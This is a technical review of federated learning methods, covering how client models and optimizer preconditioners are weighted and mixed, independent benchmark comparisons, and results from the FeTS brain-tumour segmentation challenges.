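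How large should the mixing weight be? Deng and colleagues derive an upper bound on the blend's error, and the weight that minimizes it has the form $A/(A+B)$. $A$ grows with the global model's loss and with the difference between the client's data and everyone else's. $B$ shrinks as the client collects more examples. A client with plenty of unusual data should therefore rely mostly on its local model. Nobody knows $A$ and $B$ in practice, so the client learns the weight by gradient descent:

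$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i-\eta\,\bigl\langle v_i-w,\ \nabla f_i(\bar v_i)\bigr\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions. The weight rises if moving from the global model towards the local one would lower the client's loss.

Deng and colleagues tested APFL with 100 clients that each held data from two classes. They scored every model on new data from the same two classes as the client's training data. The table gives average accuracy after 100 rounds.

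| Model | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, global model | 32.5% | 93.8% |
| FedAvg, after a few local steps | 83.2% | 97.8% |
| APFL, mixing weight fixed at 0.25 | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| APFL, mixing weight fixed at 0.75 | 89.0% | 97.9% |
| APFL, learned mixing weight | 88.9% | 98.1% |

The global model's 32.5% and the personal model's 88.9% measure different abilities. The global model has to choose among ten classes, while a personal model has seen only two and would score about 50% by guessing between them. This is why ten local steps raise the global model's accuracy by 51 points, even though they teach it little more than which classes the client has. APFL improves on that adjusted model by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point on MNIST, which is a better measure of its own contribution. The personal scores cannot be compared with the accuracies of global models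 in earlier tables, because a personal model that scores 89% on its client's two classes may never recognize the other eight.

Neither test included clients that trained alone. Morafah and colleagues found that such clients do about as well as federated ones under extreme label skew, so clients may be able to get part of APFL's advantage without communicating. When all clients had the same data distribution, mixing did not help, and the FedAvg and SCAFFOLD models generalized better.

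The learned mixing weight made no visible difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. One reason to expect this is that the client trains $v_i$ through the blend, so $v_i$ can compensate for the global model's share. If the global model is at 0.50 and Dora's mixing weight is 0.25, her local part can move to −1.5, which makes the blend $0.25\times(-1.5)+0.75\times0.50=0$, her own optimum. With enough training, every positive weight in this example leads to the same blend, so the weight mainly affects how fast a client moves away from the global model. Learning the weight may matter more when some clients' data are more unusual than others'. APFL with learned weights generalized about equally well on three synthetic datasets with different amounts of skew.

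### Choosing among peers

A global model contains contributions from every client, including those whose data are useless to Dora. Kiselman and Levy (2026), in *SP-CACW*, drop the global model and choose, for one target client, how much to trust each of the others. At every step, the target client sends out its model, receives a gradient from each peer and follows a weighted average. A peer's bias $b_i$ is the difference between its true gradient and the target's, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise in the gradients it sends. If the biases stay the same size during training, the weights that minimize a bound on the target's error are

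$$\alpha_i=\frac{\max\{0,\ \theta-(1+2L\eta)\lVert b_i\rVert^2\}}{2L\eta\,\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta$ is the number that makes the weights add up to one.

Suppose $L\eta$ is 0.1 and all clients have a noise variance of 1. A peer with a squared bias of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2, a peer with a squared bias of 1 gets 0, and the target keeps the remaining 0.8. If $L\eta$ is 0.01, both peers get a weight of 0, because small steps average out the target's own noise but not the peers' bias. It always helps to include clients with the same data as the target. With 16 such clients, counting the target, the bound on the average squared gradient is a quarter of the bound for training alone.

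The biases are unknown, so the method estimates them from a running average of the differences between gradients. Kiselman and Levy report that it matched or beat strong personalized and clustering methods on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the Shakespeare text. The method requires exchanging gradients at every step, so it is more suitable for a few hospitals than for a million phones.

### Sharing several experts

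Mixture-of-experts FedMix sits between one model for everybody and one model per client. All clients share $K$ models, the experts, and a client's prediction is

$$p(y\mid x,s)=\sum_{z=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,z)\,p_s(z\mid x),$$

where $p_s(z\mid x)$ is the share that client $s$ assigns to expert $z$ for input $x$. A small local network, the gate, computes these shares and stays on the device. When the server averages the updates to an expert, clients that rely on it more have more influence.

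Reisser and colleagues used four experts, which quadruples communication. On handwritten characters, training transferred 943 GB instead of FedAvg's 236 GB. They also ran FedAvg with a network about four times as large, so that both methods sent the same amount per round, and the experts still did better on CIFAR-10. The label skew in that test was mild, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, and the scores again come from personal models fine-tuned on each client's own data.

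Mixing models helped most clearly where no single model could have worked. Reisser and colleagues divided 20 clients with the same kind of images into four groups, each with its own way of labeling the classes, so the correct label for an image depended on the client. With four experts, the gates sorted the clients into these groups within ten rounds. With three experts, one expert had to serve two groups.

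For the experts to specialize, the designer has to specify how the clients differ. When clients held digits rotated by different angles, grouping examples by angle worked, while grouping them by digit helped at first but eventually did harm. Reisser and colleagues concede that knowing the source of the differences in advance is a very strong assumption for a real system.

### Combining FedProx with FedNova

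Combined FedMix returns to a single global model. Clients train with the FedProx penalty, and the server divides each update by the client's number of local steps, as FedNova does. Huang and Hu expected the combination to outperform both FedProx and FedNova.

The simulations used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, with ten clients. Ordinary clients had an even mix of classes, while skewed clients had a Zipf distribution, in which one class makes up more than half of the examples and most classes are rare. With ten ordinary clients, FedAvg reached 60–70% accuracy on each client's test data. Replacing one of them with a skewed client lowered the range for the other nine to 50–70%, while the skewed client scored 90–100%. The skewed client's test data had the same distribution as its training data, so a model could get more than half of the answers right by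 always predicting the most common class.

Unequal amounts of data did no lasting harm to accuracy. A client with 600 training examples instead of 6,000 lagged for the first few passes, then reached the same 60–70% accuracy as the others. This agrees with NIID-Bench, where quantity skew alone rarely reduced FedAvg's accuracy.

Under label skew, ordinary clients' accuracy stayed between 50% and 70% for most of training with all four algorithms. It barely exceeded 70% with FedNova, but often did so with FedProx and combined FedMix, sometimes coming close to 80%. Huang and Hu call the FedProx and FedMix results slightly better but report no averages or repeated runs. They conclude that changing local training works better than changing aggregation.

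Their experiment can't support that conclusion. In the label-skew tests, every client had 6,000 training examples and so took the same number of local steps. With equal steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, and combined FedMix is identical to FedProx, which explains why Huang and Hu found that the latter two behaved similarly. Any difference between FedNova and FedAvg in those tests must come from chance or from the code. A fair test would need both label skew and unequal numbers of steps, since FedNova addresses unequal steps.

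### Weights from training loss

Segmentation FedMix, which marks out tumours and skin lesions in medical images, changes aggregation in a way that does not depend on step counts. Some hospitals have exact outlines for their images, some have only boxes around the tumour, and others have no labels at all. The medical paper *FedMix* therefore supplements each client's share of the data with a share based on training loss:

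$$c_i=\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j},\qquad d_i=\frac{\mathcal L_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j\mathcal L_j^{\beta}},\qquad w_i=\frac{c_i+\lambda d_i}{\sum_j(c_j+\lambda d_j)}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_i$ is client $i$'s training loss and $w_i$ is its aggregation weight. The experiments used $\lambda=10$. Since the $c_i$ and the $d_i$ each add up to one, ten elevenths of the total weight depends on the loss and one eleventh on the amount of data. The exponent $\beta$ was 1.5 for breast tumours and 3 for skin lesions. If two hospitals have equally many images and losses of 0.2 and 0.1, the hospital with the higher loss gets 72% of the weight with an exponent of 1.5 and 85% with an exponent of 3.

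The formula gives the most weight to the client with the highest loss, although its stated aim is to favour reliable clients. This may be right if the client's images are difficult but correctly labelled. It is riskier for a hospital without labels, where training uses outlines drawn by the models. The loss then measures how much two models disagree, which is a sign of unreliable outlines. FedeRage also raises the influence of high losses and has the same difficulty with wrong labels. Segmentation FedMix limits the danger by discarding images on which its two models disagree too much.

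The table shows the effect of the weights alone. Scores are Dice coefficients, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. They are averaged over three clients for breast tumours and four for skin lesions.

| Labels | Task | Weights by amount of data | Weights by data and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact outlines at every client | Breast tumours | 85.7 | 86.8 |
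| Exact outlines at every client | Skin lesions | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Exact outlines at one client, none elsewhere | Breast tumours | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Exact outlines at one client, none elsewhere | Skin lesions | 86.2 | 86.9 |

The gains are around one point or less. In the last row, one client gained 3.6 points and another lost 0.8. The score of the client with the most images fell by 0.2, although the paper's text reports a 0.2 rise. The exponent was tuned for each task, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. Discarding doubtful images mattered far more. Without that step, the average score for breast tumours with one labelled client was 38 instead of 81. The evidence for the whole method is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its aggregation weights.

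### How preconditioners bias the average

The remaining methods mix the clients' optimizer state. An adaptive optimizer uses a preconditioner to rescale or rotate the gradient. Each client builds its preconditioner from the gradients it has seen, so clients with different data end up with different preconditioners.

Liu shows that this biases the average even when all clients are at the same model. Let $g_i$ be client $i$'s gradient there, $P_i$ its preconditioner, and $g$ and $\bar P$ the averages of the two over $N$ clients. Then

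$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i g_i=\bar P g+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(P_i-\bar P)(g_i-g).$$

The first term is the intended update, which applies an average preconditioner to the overall gradient. The second is an error that appears when clients differ in both their gradients and their preconditioners.

Suppose two clients are at the best shared model, where their gradients, 1 and −1, cancel. If their preconditioners are 1 and 2, the average direction is $(1\times1+2\times(-1))/2=-0.5$ instead of 0, so the server moves away from the best model. In one dimension, a preconditioner has the same effect as an aggregation weight. Dora and Emil, with equal curvatures and one local step per round, would settle at 0.67 instead of 0.50 if Emil's preconditioner were twice hers. This differs from client drift, which needs at least two local steps.

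### Mixing preconditioners at every step

FedMIX-P reduces the mismatch directly. At the start of round $r$, the server sends out the model and a shared preconditioner $P^r$, and each client starts its own preconditioner from the shared one. At local step $k$, the client uses the mixture

$$H_i^{r,k}=(1-\lambda)P^r+\lambda P_i^{r,k}$$

to transform its gradient, and afterwards it updates $P_i^{r,k}$ with that gradient. At the end of the round, it returns the change in its model and its final preconditioner. The server averages both.

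In the example, averaging each client's own preconditioner equally with a shared one of 1.5 gives 1.25 and 1.75. The average direction is then −0.25, half the original error. Mixing always multiplies the squared mismatch between the preconditioners in use and the shared one by $\lambda^2$.

Liu proves a bound for losses that need not be convex, when the server picks clients uniformly at random. It assumes that the preconditioners are symmetric matrices that stretch a gradient by a factor between $m$ and $M$. With $R$ rounds of $K$ local steps of size $\eta$, and $u=K\eta$, the average expected squared gradient is at most of order

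$$\frac{1}{m}\Bigl(\frac{\Delta}{uR}+LuV\Bigr)+\frac{1}{m^2}\Bigl(L^2M^4u^2B+\lambda^2DB'\Bigr).$$

$\Delta$ is the initial excess loss, $V$ measures noise from sampling clients and examples, and $D$ bounds how far local preconditioners stray from the shared one. $B$ and $B'$ combine the differences between clients' gradients with gradient noise. If $u$ falls as $1/\sqrt R$, the three terms that contain $u$ vanish as training gets longer. The term with $\lambda^2$ does not depend on the step size, so it vanishes only if $\lambda$ also shrinks. Choosing $\lambda$ proportional to $1/\sqrt R$ makes the whole bound fall as $1/\sqrt R$.

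A counterexample shows that a fixed mixing weight can indeed leave a permanent error. Two clients have optima of 1 and −1 and equal curvatures of 1, so the best shared model is 0. Each makes two local steps per round. Both use a preconditioner of 1 for the first step. For the second, their own preconditioners are $1+\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and both return to 1 before the server averages them. The model can then stay for ever at

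$$x=\frac{(1-\eta)\lambda\delta}{2-\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=\lambda=0.5$, this is 0.12. Smaller steps don't help, because the value approaches $\lambda\delta/2=0.125$ as they shrink. Reducing the mixing weight to 0.1 brings the model to 0.02. The example shows that no general guarantee is possible for a fixed mixing weight, but because Liu prescribes the preconditioners, it doesn't show how large the error is with a real optimizer.

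### Results for images and language

Liu tested FedMIX-P with three optimizers. Sophia scales each parameter's step by an estimate of curvature, SOAP rotates the gradient before scaling it, and Muon gives the directions in a matrix of updates about equal strength. "Local" in the table means each client runs its own optimizer and keeps its state between rounds, while the server averages only the models. All FedMIX-P runs used a fixed mixing weight of 0.5. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 300 rounds, with 10 of 100 clients per round, averaged over five runs. ResNet-18 is a common image network, and ViT-Tiny is a small Transformer for images.

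| Method | ResNet-18, Dirichlet 0.1 | ResNet-18, Dirichlet 0.05 | ViT-Tiny, Dirichlet 0.1 | ViT-Tiny, Dirichlet 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.2% | 56.8% | 27.2% | 23.4% |
| Local Sophia | 56.7% | 50.9% | 34.1% | 32.3% |
| FedMIX-P Sophia | 58.6% | 54.7% | 39.7% | 33.0% |
| Local Muon | 67.3% | 49.9% | 44.0% | 39.7% |
| FedMIX-P Muon | 72.7% | 66.9% | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| Local SOAP | 68.4% | 58.2% | 49.4% | 41.7% |
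| FedMIX-P SOAP | 70.3% | 65.2% | 51.6% | 48.5% |

Mixing helped every optimizer in every setting. On ResNet-18, it helped more under the stronger skew, as would be expected if mismatched preconditioners cause the damage. The largest gain was on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where Muon rose from 34.8% to 54.2% on ResNet-18. In some cases, a good optimizer still mattered more than mixing. For example, Sophia with mixing did worse than plain FedAvg on ResNet-18.

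The gains nearly disappeared when training started from a large pretrained Transformer. On CIFAR-100, mixing added 0.1 to 0.2 points to accuracies of about 90%, and FedAvg alone reached 89.3%. That test also used a different network and fewer rounds, so pretraining may not be the only reason.

In the language simulations, Liu trained LLaMA-type models on web text for 100 rounds, with 4 of 20 clients participating in each. The table shows perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely next tokens.

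| Method | 60 million parameters | 130 million | 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 173.5 | 192.1 | 211.5 |
| Local Sophia | 55.3 | 53.8 | 33.8 |
| FedMIX-P Sophia | 47.7 | 42.6 | 32.6 |
| Local Muon | 35.0 | 31.7 | 28.9 |
| FedMIX-P Muon | 31.3 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| Local SOAP | 30.2 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| FedMIX-P SOAP | 27.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement over FedAvg comes from using a modern optimizer. Mixing lowers SOAP's perplexity by a further 4–9%. The paper leaves unclear how much the clients' data differed here, because it describes only Dirichlet splits, which need class labels, and web text has none.

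### Which mixing weight works best

The bound is smallest when $\lambda$ is zero and all clients use only the shared preconditioner, but this setting performed worst in the experiments. The table gives accuracy for SOAP on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05.

| Share of the client's own preconditioner | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3% |
| 0.1 | 62.6% |
| 0.3 | 63.2% |
| 0.5 | 65.2% |
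| 0.6 | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 58.9% |
| 1 | 61.3% |

The two results are compatible because an upper bound on error can omit a benefit. The theorem's bound includes the harm from mismatched preconditioners but not the benefit of a preconditioner that adapts to the client's current gradients, which is why people use these optimizers. Any weight between 0.1 and 0.8 came within 3 points of the best, so a designer has some latitude in choosing one. The dip at 0.9 looks like chance, so smaller differences may not mean much. Liu did not report a test of the shrinking weights that the theorem requires.

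Part of the gain comes from synchronizing the preconditioners rather than mixing them. Accuracy was 58.2% with ordinary local SOAP, where a client keeps its preconditioner until the server picks that client again, on average ten rounds later. Starting each round from the shared preconditioner, with no mixing afterwards, raised accuracy to 61.3%, and mixing raised it to 65.2%. On ViT-Tiny, synchronization added 4.2 points and mixing added 2.6.

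Sending preconditioners doubled communication on ViT-Tiny, from 22.8 to 45.6 MB per round. A compressed version needed 25.1 MB and reached 47.9%, compared with 48.5% for the full version and 41.7% for local SOAP. The extra computation was negligible.

The theorem does not cover any of the three optimizers as used in practice. It leaves out momentum and clipping, and Muon, which had the largest gains, is not a linear preconditioner. Liu specifies practical versions of all three in an appendix but says they are not the implementations behind the published results. To repeat the experiments exactly, other researchers would have to wait for the code.

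### Separate weights for each parameter

A server can also use curvature when it combines the models after local training. FedAvg gives each client one weight for the entire model, although a client's data may provide a lot of information about one parameter and little about another. Suppose a model has two parameters. Dora's optimum is 0 for both and Emil's is 1 for both. Dora's loss has a curvature of 4 in the first parameter and 1 in the second, and Emil's has the reverse. The best shared model is 0.2 in the first parameter and 0.8 in the second. If both clients train to their own optima, FedAvg gives both parameters the same value whatever the client weights, such as 0.5 when the weights are equal. Weighting each parameter by the clients' curvatures gives the best values, 0.2 and 0.8.

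Calculating curvature for a large network takes a lot of compute, so a common substitute is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter affects the model's predictions. Chang, He and Hao (January 2026) use the Fisher information to set weights in Fisher-informed parameterwise aggregation.

FedPM, by Ishii and colleagues (2026), similarly uses preconditioners when the server mixes the clients' parameters. According to Liu, its theory focuses on strongly convex losses and a single local step. The clients' preconditioners cannot diverge within a round that has only one step, and this divergence is the problem that FedMIX-P addresses. Mixing at the server also happens after local training, so it cannot change the path each client has taken. This makes no difference in the two-parameter example, because both clients reach their optima whatever path they take.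 In a neural network, however, a client's training could end at many different points, and the preconditioner helps determine which one it reaches.

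## What independent comparisons and competitions show

Most of the tests in the last three sections come from the people who invented the method being tested. They chose the data split, the network and the number of rounds, and they had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Researchers with no method of their own in the comparison usually find smaller gains over FedAvg and no method that is best in every setting. NIID-Bench was one such comparison, and later ones had similar results. These comparisons barely cover participation weights or the FedMix methods.

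### Medical images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Debunking Optimization Myths in Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification*, compared FedAvg with five newer methods on images of colorectal tissue and of blood cells. They split the images among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The newer methods all change local training by adding a penalty or a correction, looking for flat regions of the loss, or both. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for an even split and for a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.1.

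| Method | Colorectal, even | Colorectal, skewed | Blood cells, even | Blood cells, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 95.02% | 93.88% | 96.91% | 92.69% |
| FedDyn | 95.17% | 94.58% | 97.82% | 96.89% |
| FedSAM | 95.21% | 94.09% | 96.99% | 93.57% |
| FedSpeed | 95.38% | 94.73% | 97.94% | 97.16% |
| FedSMOO | 95.37% | 94.81% | 97.99% | 97.15% |
| FedGamma | 93.66% | 89.79% | 96.65% | 93.49% |

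With skewed data, FedAvg was 0.93 percentage points less accurate than the best method on colorectal images and 4.47 points less accurate on blood cells. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of method has only a limited effect. That conclusion is fair for the colorectal images, but on blood cells FedAvg misclassified 7.3% of the images and FedSpeed 2.8%, so FedAvg made about 2.6 times as many mistakes.

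Longer local training closed most of the gap. When clients went through their data once per round, FedDyn beat FedAvg by 14.4 points on blood cells. Its lead fell to 1.1 points with five passes and 0.1 with 20. On colorectal images, FedSMOO led FedAvg by 3.5 points with one pass and 0.4 with five, but trailed by 0.4 with 20. A paper that tested only one pass per round could therefore report a large gain that FedAvg's users could get by increasing the number of passes.

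The local learning rate, or step size, mattered even more. All six methods did well at 0.001. At 0.01, accuracy on colorectal images fell to 24% for FedSpeed and 19% for FedSMOO, while FedSAM, which had trailed both at 0.001, still reached 42%. At 0.1, every method scored about 19% on blood cells.

Changing the local optimizer had similarly large effects. FedAvg scored over 93% with plain gradient steps and as little as 20% with RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer. FedDyn fell to 45% on colorectal images and 30% on blood cells with Adam, another adaptive optimizer. But adaptive optimizers rescale each step, so a learning rate that suits plain gradient descent can be far too large for them. Lee and colleagues do not report choosing a separate rate for each optimizer, so their result shows how much an untuned optimizer can lower scores, but not whether the optimizer would still matter more than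 the method if both were well tuned.

### How unequal tuning creates an advantage

Comparing two methods with identical settings can be misleading. Suppose both can reach the same accuracy, one with a learning rate of 0.001 and the other with 0.01. If a researcher runs both at either rate, the method suited to that rate will appear better. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each method, choose each method's best setting on validation data, and then score each method once on separate test data.

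Many papers instead run the older methods with the new method's settings. A July 2026 paper on finding lung nodules, *Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification*, gave every baseline the optimizer, learning rates and batch size of its own system. To make up for any disadvantage, it also trained the baselines for 150 rounds rather than 100. Extra rounds help a model that needs more training, but they can't correct a learning rate that is too high.

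The outcome of a comparison can depend on a single setting. In *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems* (2025), FedProx reached 58.5% accuracy with a penalty strength of 0.01 and 71.9% with 0.04, while FedAvg reached 28.9%. A new method that scored 65% would beat FedProx by 6.5 points if the penalty strength were 0.01, but trail it by 6.9 points if it were 0.04.

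Settings that suit one dataset or network may not suit another. *Generalizable Hyperparameter Optimization for Federated Learning on Non-IID Cancer Images* (2026) tested this with clients that held images of ovarian and colon cancer. SqueezeNet, a small image network, had an F1 score (a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.954 with settings tuned on the ovarian images and about 0.91 with those tuned on the colon images. AlexNet, an older network, did best with the colon settings.

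Trying more settings for one method also favours it by chance. If accuracy varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of four equally good settings will score on average about 1.0 point higher than a single run, and the best of ten about 1.5 points higher. NIID-Bench gave FedProx this advantage by reporting the best of four penalty strengths. Many differences between federated methods are no larger than this advantage.

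### Two comparisons with little tuning

*Flower Hub* (Gao, Naseri and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for sharing federated experiments so that others can rerun them. Most of its creators work at Flower Labs, universities or other firms, and they have a stake in the platform rather than in any of the six methods they compared. Four of the methods change how the server applies the average update. FedAvgM adds momentum, while FedAdam, FedAdagrad and FedYogi treat the update as a gradient and pass it through an adaptive optimizer.

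The five tasks are closer to real uses than most image benchmarks:

- outlining brain tumours in scans from five sites
- detecting fraud at five simulated banks
- answering legal questions with a language model of 3 billion parameters, where each of five clients holds a different kind of legal task
- recognizing phishing addresses, with 100 clients
- identifying city sounds, with 50 clients.

Each task has its own quality measure, scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The table gives averages over three runs.

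| Method | Tumours | Fraud | Legal | Phishing | Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.57 | 56.40 | 72.15 | 98.45 | 48.70 |
| FedProx | 78.58 | 55.21 | 72.29 | 98.48 | 52.56 |
| FedAvgM | 78.31 | 54.86 | 71.96 | 98.38 | 47.44 |
| FedAdam | 73.57 | 14.71 | 70.02 | 93.64 | 25.78 |
| FedAdagrad | 64.02 | 44.80 | 72.97 | 91.02 | 22.54 |
| FedYogi | 75.18 | 2.88 | 70.19 | 94.80 | 27.80 |

FedProx came first on three tasks, FedAvg on one and FedAdagrad on one. Two of FedProx's wins were by 0.03 points or less. The third, on sounds, was by 3.9 points, but its three runs had a standard deviation of 3.7, so even that lead could be due to chance. FedAvg was within a point of the best method on every task except sounds.

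Gao and colleagues used a shared set of hyperparameters without extensive tuning. They trained for 10 rounds on the legal task, 100 on sounds and 20 on the others. They attribute the adaptive methods' poor results to sensitivity to settings such as the server's learning rate. FedYogi's score of 2.88 on fraud therefore shows how poorly it can perform without tuning, not the best it can achieve.

*A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on standard image datasets, again with short training. All ten clients took part in each of 25 rounds. The Dirichlet parameter was 0.5, and the local optimizer used its default settings. FedAdam was the most accurate method on handwritten digits (96.2%, against 95.2% for FedAvg). FedMedian, which takes the median of each parameter instead of the mean, was the most accurate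 on pictures of clothing.

The models were still far from fully trained. With an even split of CIFAR-10, FedProx reached 43% accuracy after 25 rounds, whereas FedAvg reached 70% in NIID-Bench after 50 rounds with more local training. A ranking at this stage may mainly reflect how quickly each method improves in the early rounds.

A larger test on handwritten digits, with 20 clients and 50 rounds, supports this reading. Under skew, FedAvgM trailed FedAvg by 18 points in the smaller test but by 3 in the larger one. FedMedian went from 2 points behind FedAvg to almost 2 points ahead. The methods' relative performance therefore changed in the larger test, although Makris and colleagues say it did not.

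The two comparisons also differ on FedAdam. It was the best method on digits for Makris and colleagues, but it did worse than FedAvg on all five tasks in Flower Hub, by 2 to 42 points. Different data may explain part of the difference, but the settings may explain just as much, since neither group tuned the methods individually.

### The brain-tumour challenge

A competition can avoid some of these problems, because each entrant tunes their own method and somebody else scores it. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge* (Pati, 2021) describes the first federated learning competition, in which entrants look for the best way to combine models that hospitals have trained to outline brain tumours. The organizers ran it in 2021, 2022 and 2024. They simulate the hospitals on one machine, but the scans are real and each is labelled with the institution that made it.

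All entrants must use the same U-Net, a standard network for outlining regions in images, and the same 1,251 training cases, which the organizers divide among 23 institutions. Entrants may change how the server weights the institutions' models, which institutions train in each round, the learning rate, and the number of local passes, so differences between entries come from these choices. The organizers retrain every entry themselves and test it on 570 patients whose scans the entrants have never seen.

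Most entries modify FedAvg's weights. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the seven entries from 2022. Six of them scored each hospital on its number of cases and on at least one other measure, which could be how close its model was to the average, how high its loss still was, or how much its loss had recently fallen. They then added or multiplied the scores and rescaled the results to get weights that add up to one.

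For example, suppose one hospital has 100 scans and a loss of 0.4, and another has 300 scans and a loss of 0.1. The first hospital has 25% of the scans and 80% of the summed loss. Averaging these two shares gives it 52.5% of the weight. Multiplying them, then rescaling so that the two hospitals' weights sum to 100%, gives it 57%. FedAvg would give it 25%.

FLSTAR, the winning team in 2022, weighted each site by its amount of data multiplied by its validation loss. The similar rule in segmentation FedMix adds the shares of data and loss instead of multiplying them. But FLSTAR also trained only on the six largest sites, so its win can't be credited to the weights alone. The ranking counts every test patient equally, so it doesn't specifically reward a model for serving small hospitals well.

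Zenk and colleagues conclude that adaptive weights and selecting only some hospitals per round both improve results. The evidence for adaptive weights comes largely from the teams' own experiments, which differed too much to show which rule is best. The ranking includes no plain FedAvg entry. The evidence for selection is also mixed. The five teams that selected hospitals finished first, second, fourth, fifth and sixth, and the two that always used every hospital finished third and last.

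### Who won in 2024, and by how much

The 2024 results appear in *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024*, by Linardos, Pati and colleagues (2025). The table lists the six entries. The Dice scores measure overlap with the experts' outlines and are averaged over three tumour regions.

| Entry | What determines a hospital's weight | Dice | Rank for outlines | Rank for speed | Overall rank |
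|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPOD | amount of data, fall in loss this round, level of loss | 74.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| HTTUAS, recommender | similarity to the average model | 71.2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| FedPID | amount of data, latest fall in loss, total fall since the start | 74.1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| HTTUAS, reinforcement learning | similarity to the average model | 69.0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Flair | validation loss, with a penalty for overfitting | 66.3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
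| Tick-Tack | change between successive models | 63.6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

FedPOD won, but the result depended on the weight given to speed. For each patient, the organizers ranked the entries on each of the three regions by Dice score and by the distance between the predicted and true boundaries, which gives six ranks. They counted each entry's speed rank three times, so speed made up a third of the total. FedPOD's average rank was 2.98 for outlines and 1 for speed, or 2.32 overall. FedPID's was 2.81 for outlines and 4 for speed, or 3.21 overall. FedPID would have beaten FedPOD only if speed had made up less than about 5% of the total.

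Speed here means how soon a model becomes accurate in simulated time. The organizers used measurements from a real federation to estimate how long training and communication would take at each hospital, and a round lasts until its slowest hospital finishes. The simulation stops after one week. A rule that waits for a large hospital in every round therefore loses points for speed, even if its final model is good.

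The 2024 results don't include plain FedAvg either, so the margin over that baseline is unknown. FedPOD's average Dice score was 0.7 points above FedPID's and 11 points above the last entry's. The entries also differed in client selection and learning rates, and the published spread of scores measures variation between patients, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary between repeated training runs. The competition is good evidence that some complete methods work better than others, but weak evidence about the effect of aggregation weights alone.

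### How FedPOD weights hospitals

In their own paper, Kim, Yie and Lee (2025), in *FedPOD*, give hospital $j$ the weight

$$w_j = 0.2\,\frac{s_j}{S}+0.7\,\frac{k_j}{K}+0.1\,\frac{m_j}{I},$$

where $s_j$ is its number of scans, $k_j$ is its share of the scans times the fall in its validation loss during the round, and $m_j$ is its share of the scans times its loss accumulated over the round. $S$, $K$ and $I$ are the sums of these quantities over the hospitals present.

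Suppose hospital A has 300 scans and its loss falls from 0.40 to 0.35, while hospital B has 100 scans and its loss falls from 0.60 to 0.30. B accounts for two thirds of the combined improvement. If the last term uses each hospital's average loss, B gets 55% of the weight with a quarter of the scans.

The formula can give a hospital a negative weight when its loss rises. If A's loss went up by 0.04 and B's fell by 0.16, $k$ would be −0.03 for A and 0.04 for B. Their sum is only 0.01, so their shares would be −3 and 4, and the server would subtract three times A's model from four times B's. The published formula has no safeguard against this.

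FedPOD also makes participation unequal on purpose. Only six large hospitals train in the first five rounds. The server then adds two randomly chosen smaller hospitals in each of the next five rounds and four in each of the five after that. If 17 of the 23 institutions are in the smaller group, each of those 17 takes part in about 1.8 of the first 15 rounds on average, while the large ones take part in all 15. The large hospitals use only part of their data in each round, which limits the imbalance, but the weights do not correct for participation.

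Kim and colleagues compared FedPOD only with its predecessor, FedPIDAvg. FedPOD's Dice score was 2 points higher for the whole tumour, but 3.5 points lower for the part that takes up contrast dye and 6 points lower for the tumour core. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need the same hospitals to return in every round, because it measures each hospital's loss before and after local training in the same round.

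### A harder test for 2027

*The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, in which the number of cases will vary more between hospitals. The 26 training sites have between 4 and 542 cases each, and 19 have fewer than 50. Under FedAvg, the largest site would count about 136 times as much as the smallest.

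Entrants will again outline tumours, and in a second task they will distinguish gliomas from meningiomas, two common kinds of brain tumour. Sixteen sites have only gliomas in their training data and two have only meningiomas. Most sites therefore have just one class, a severe label skew that comes from real institutions rather than from an artificial split. A model could also learn to recognize the site's scanner instead of the tumour.

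The organizers lock the network and let entrants edit only two files, one for local training and one for aggregation. Speed will count for 20% of the score instead of a third. There are no results yet, but the organizers could easily include a baseline in them, since they supply weighted FedAvg and two other simple rules as starting points.

The rules would allow some FedMix methods but not others. Hospitals may send model parameters, metrics and technical information about the protocol, which would suit segmentation FedMix, with its loss-based weights, and combined FedMix. Averaged-data FedMix would probably break the rules because averaged images are not on that list. Mixture-of-experts FedMix would not meet the requirement to leave the network unchanged.

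### Participation weights and FedMix remain untested

None of these independent tests covers inverse-probability weighting, FedAU or any of the FedMix methods. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from NIID-Bench, which tested FedProx and FedNova separately but not together as in combined FedMix, and from FeTS, where some entries used weights like those of segmentation FedMix.

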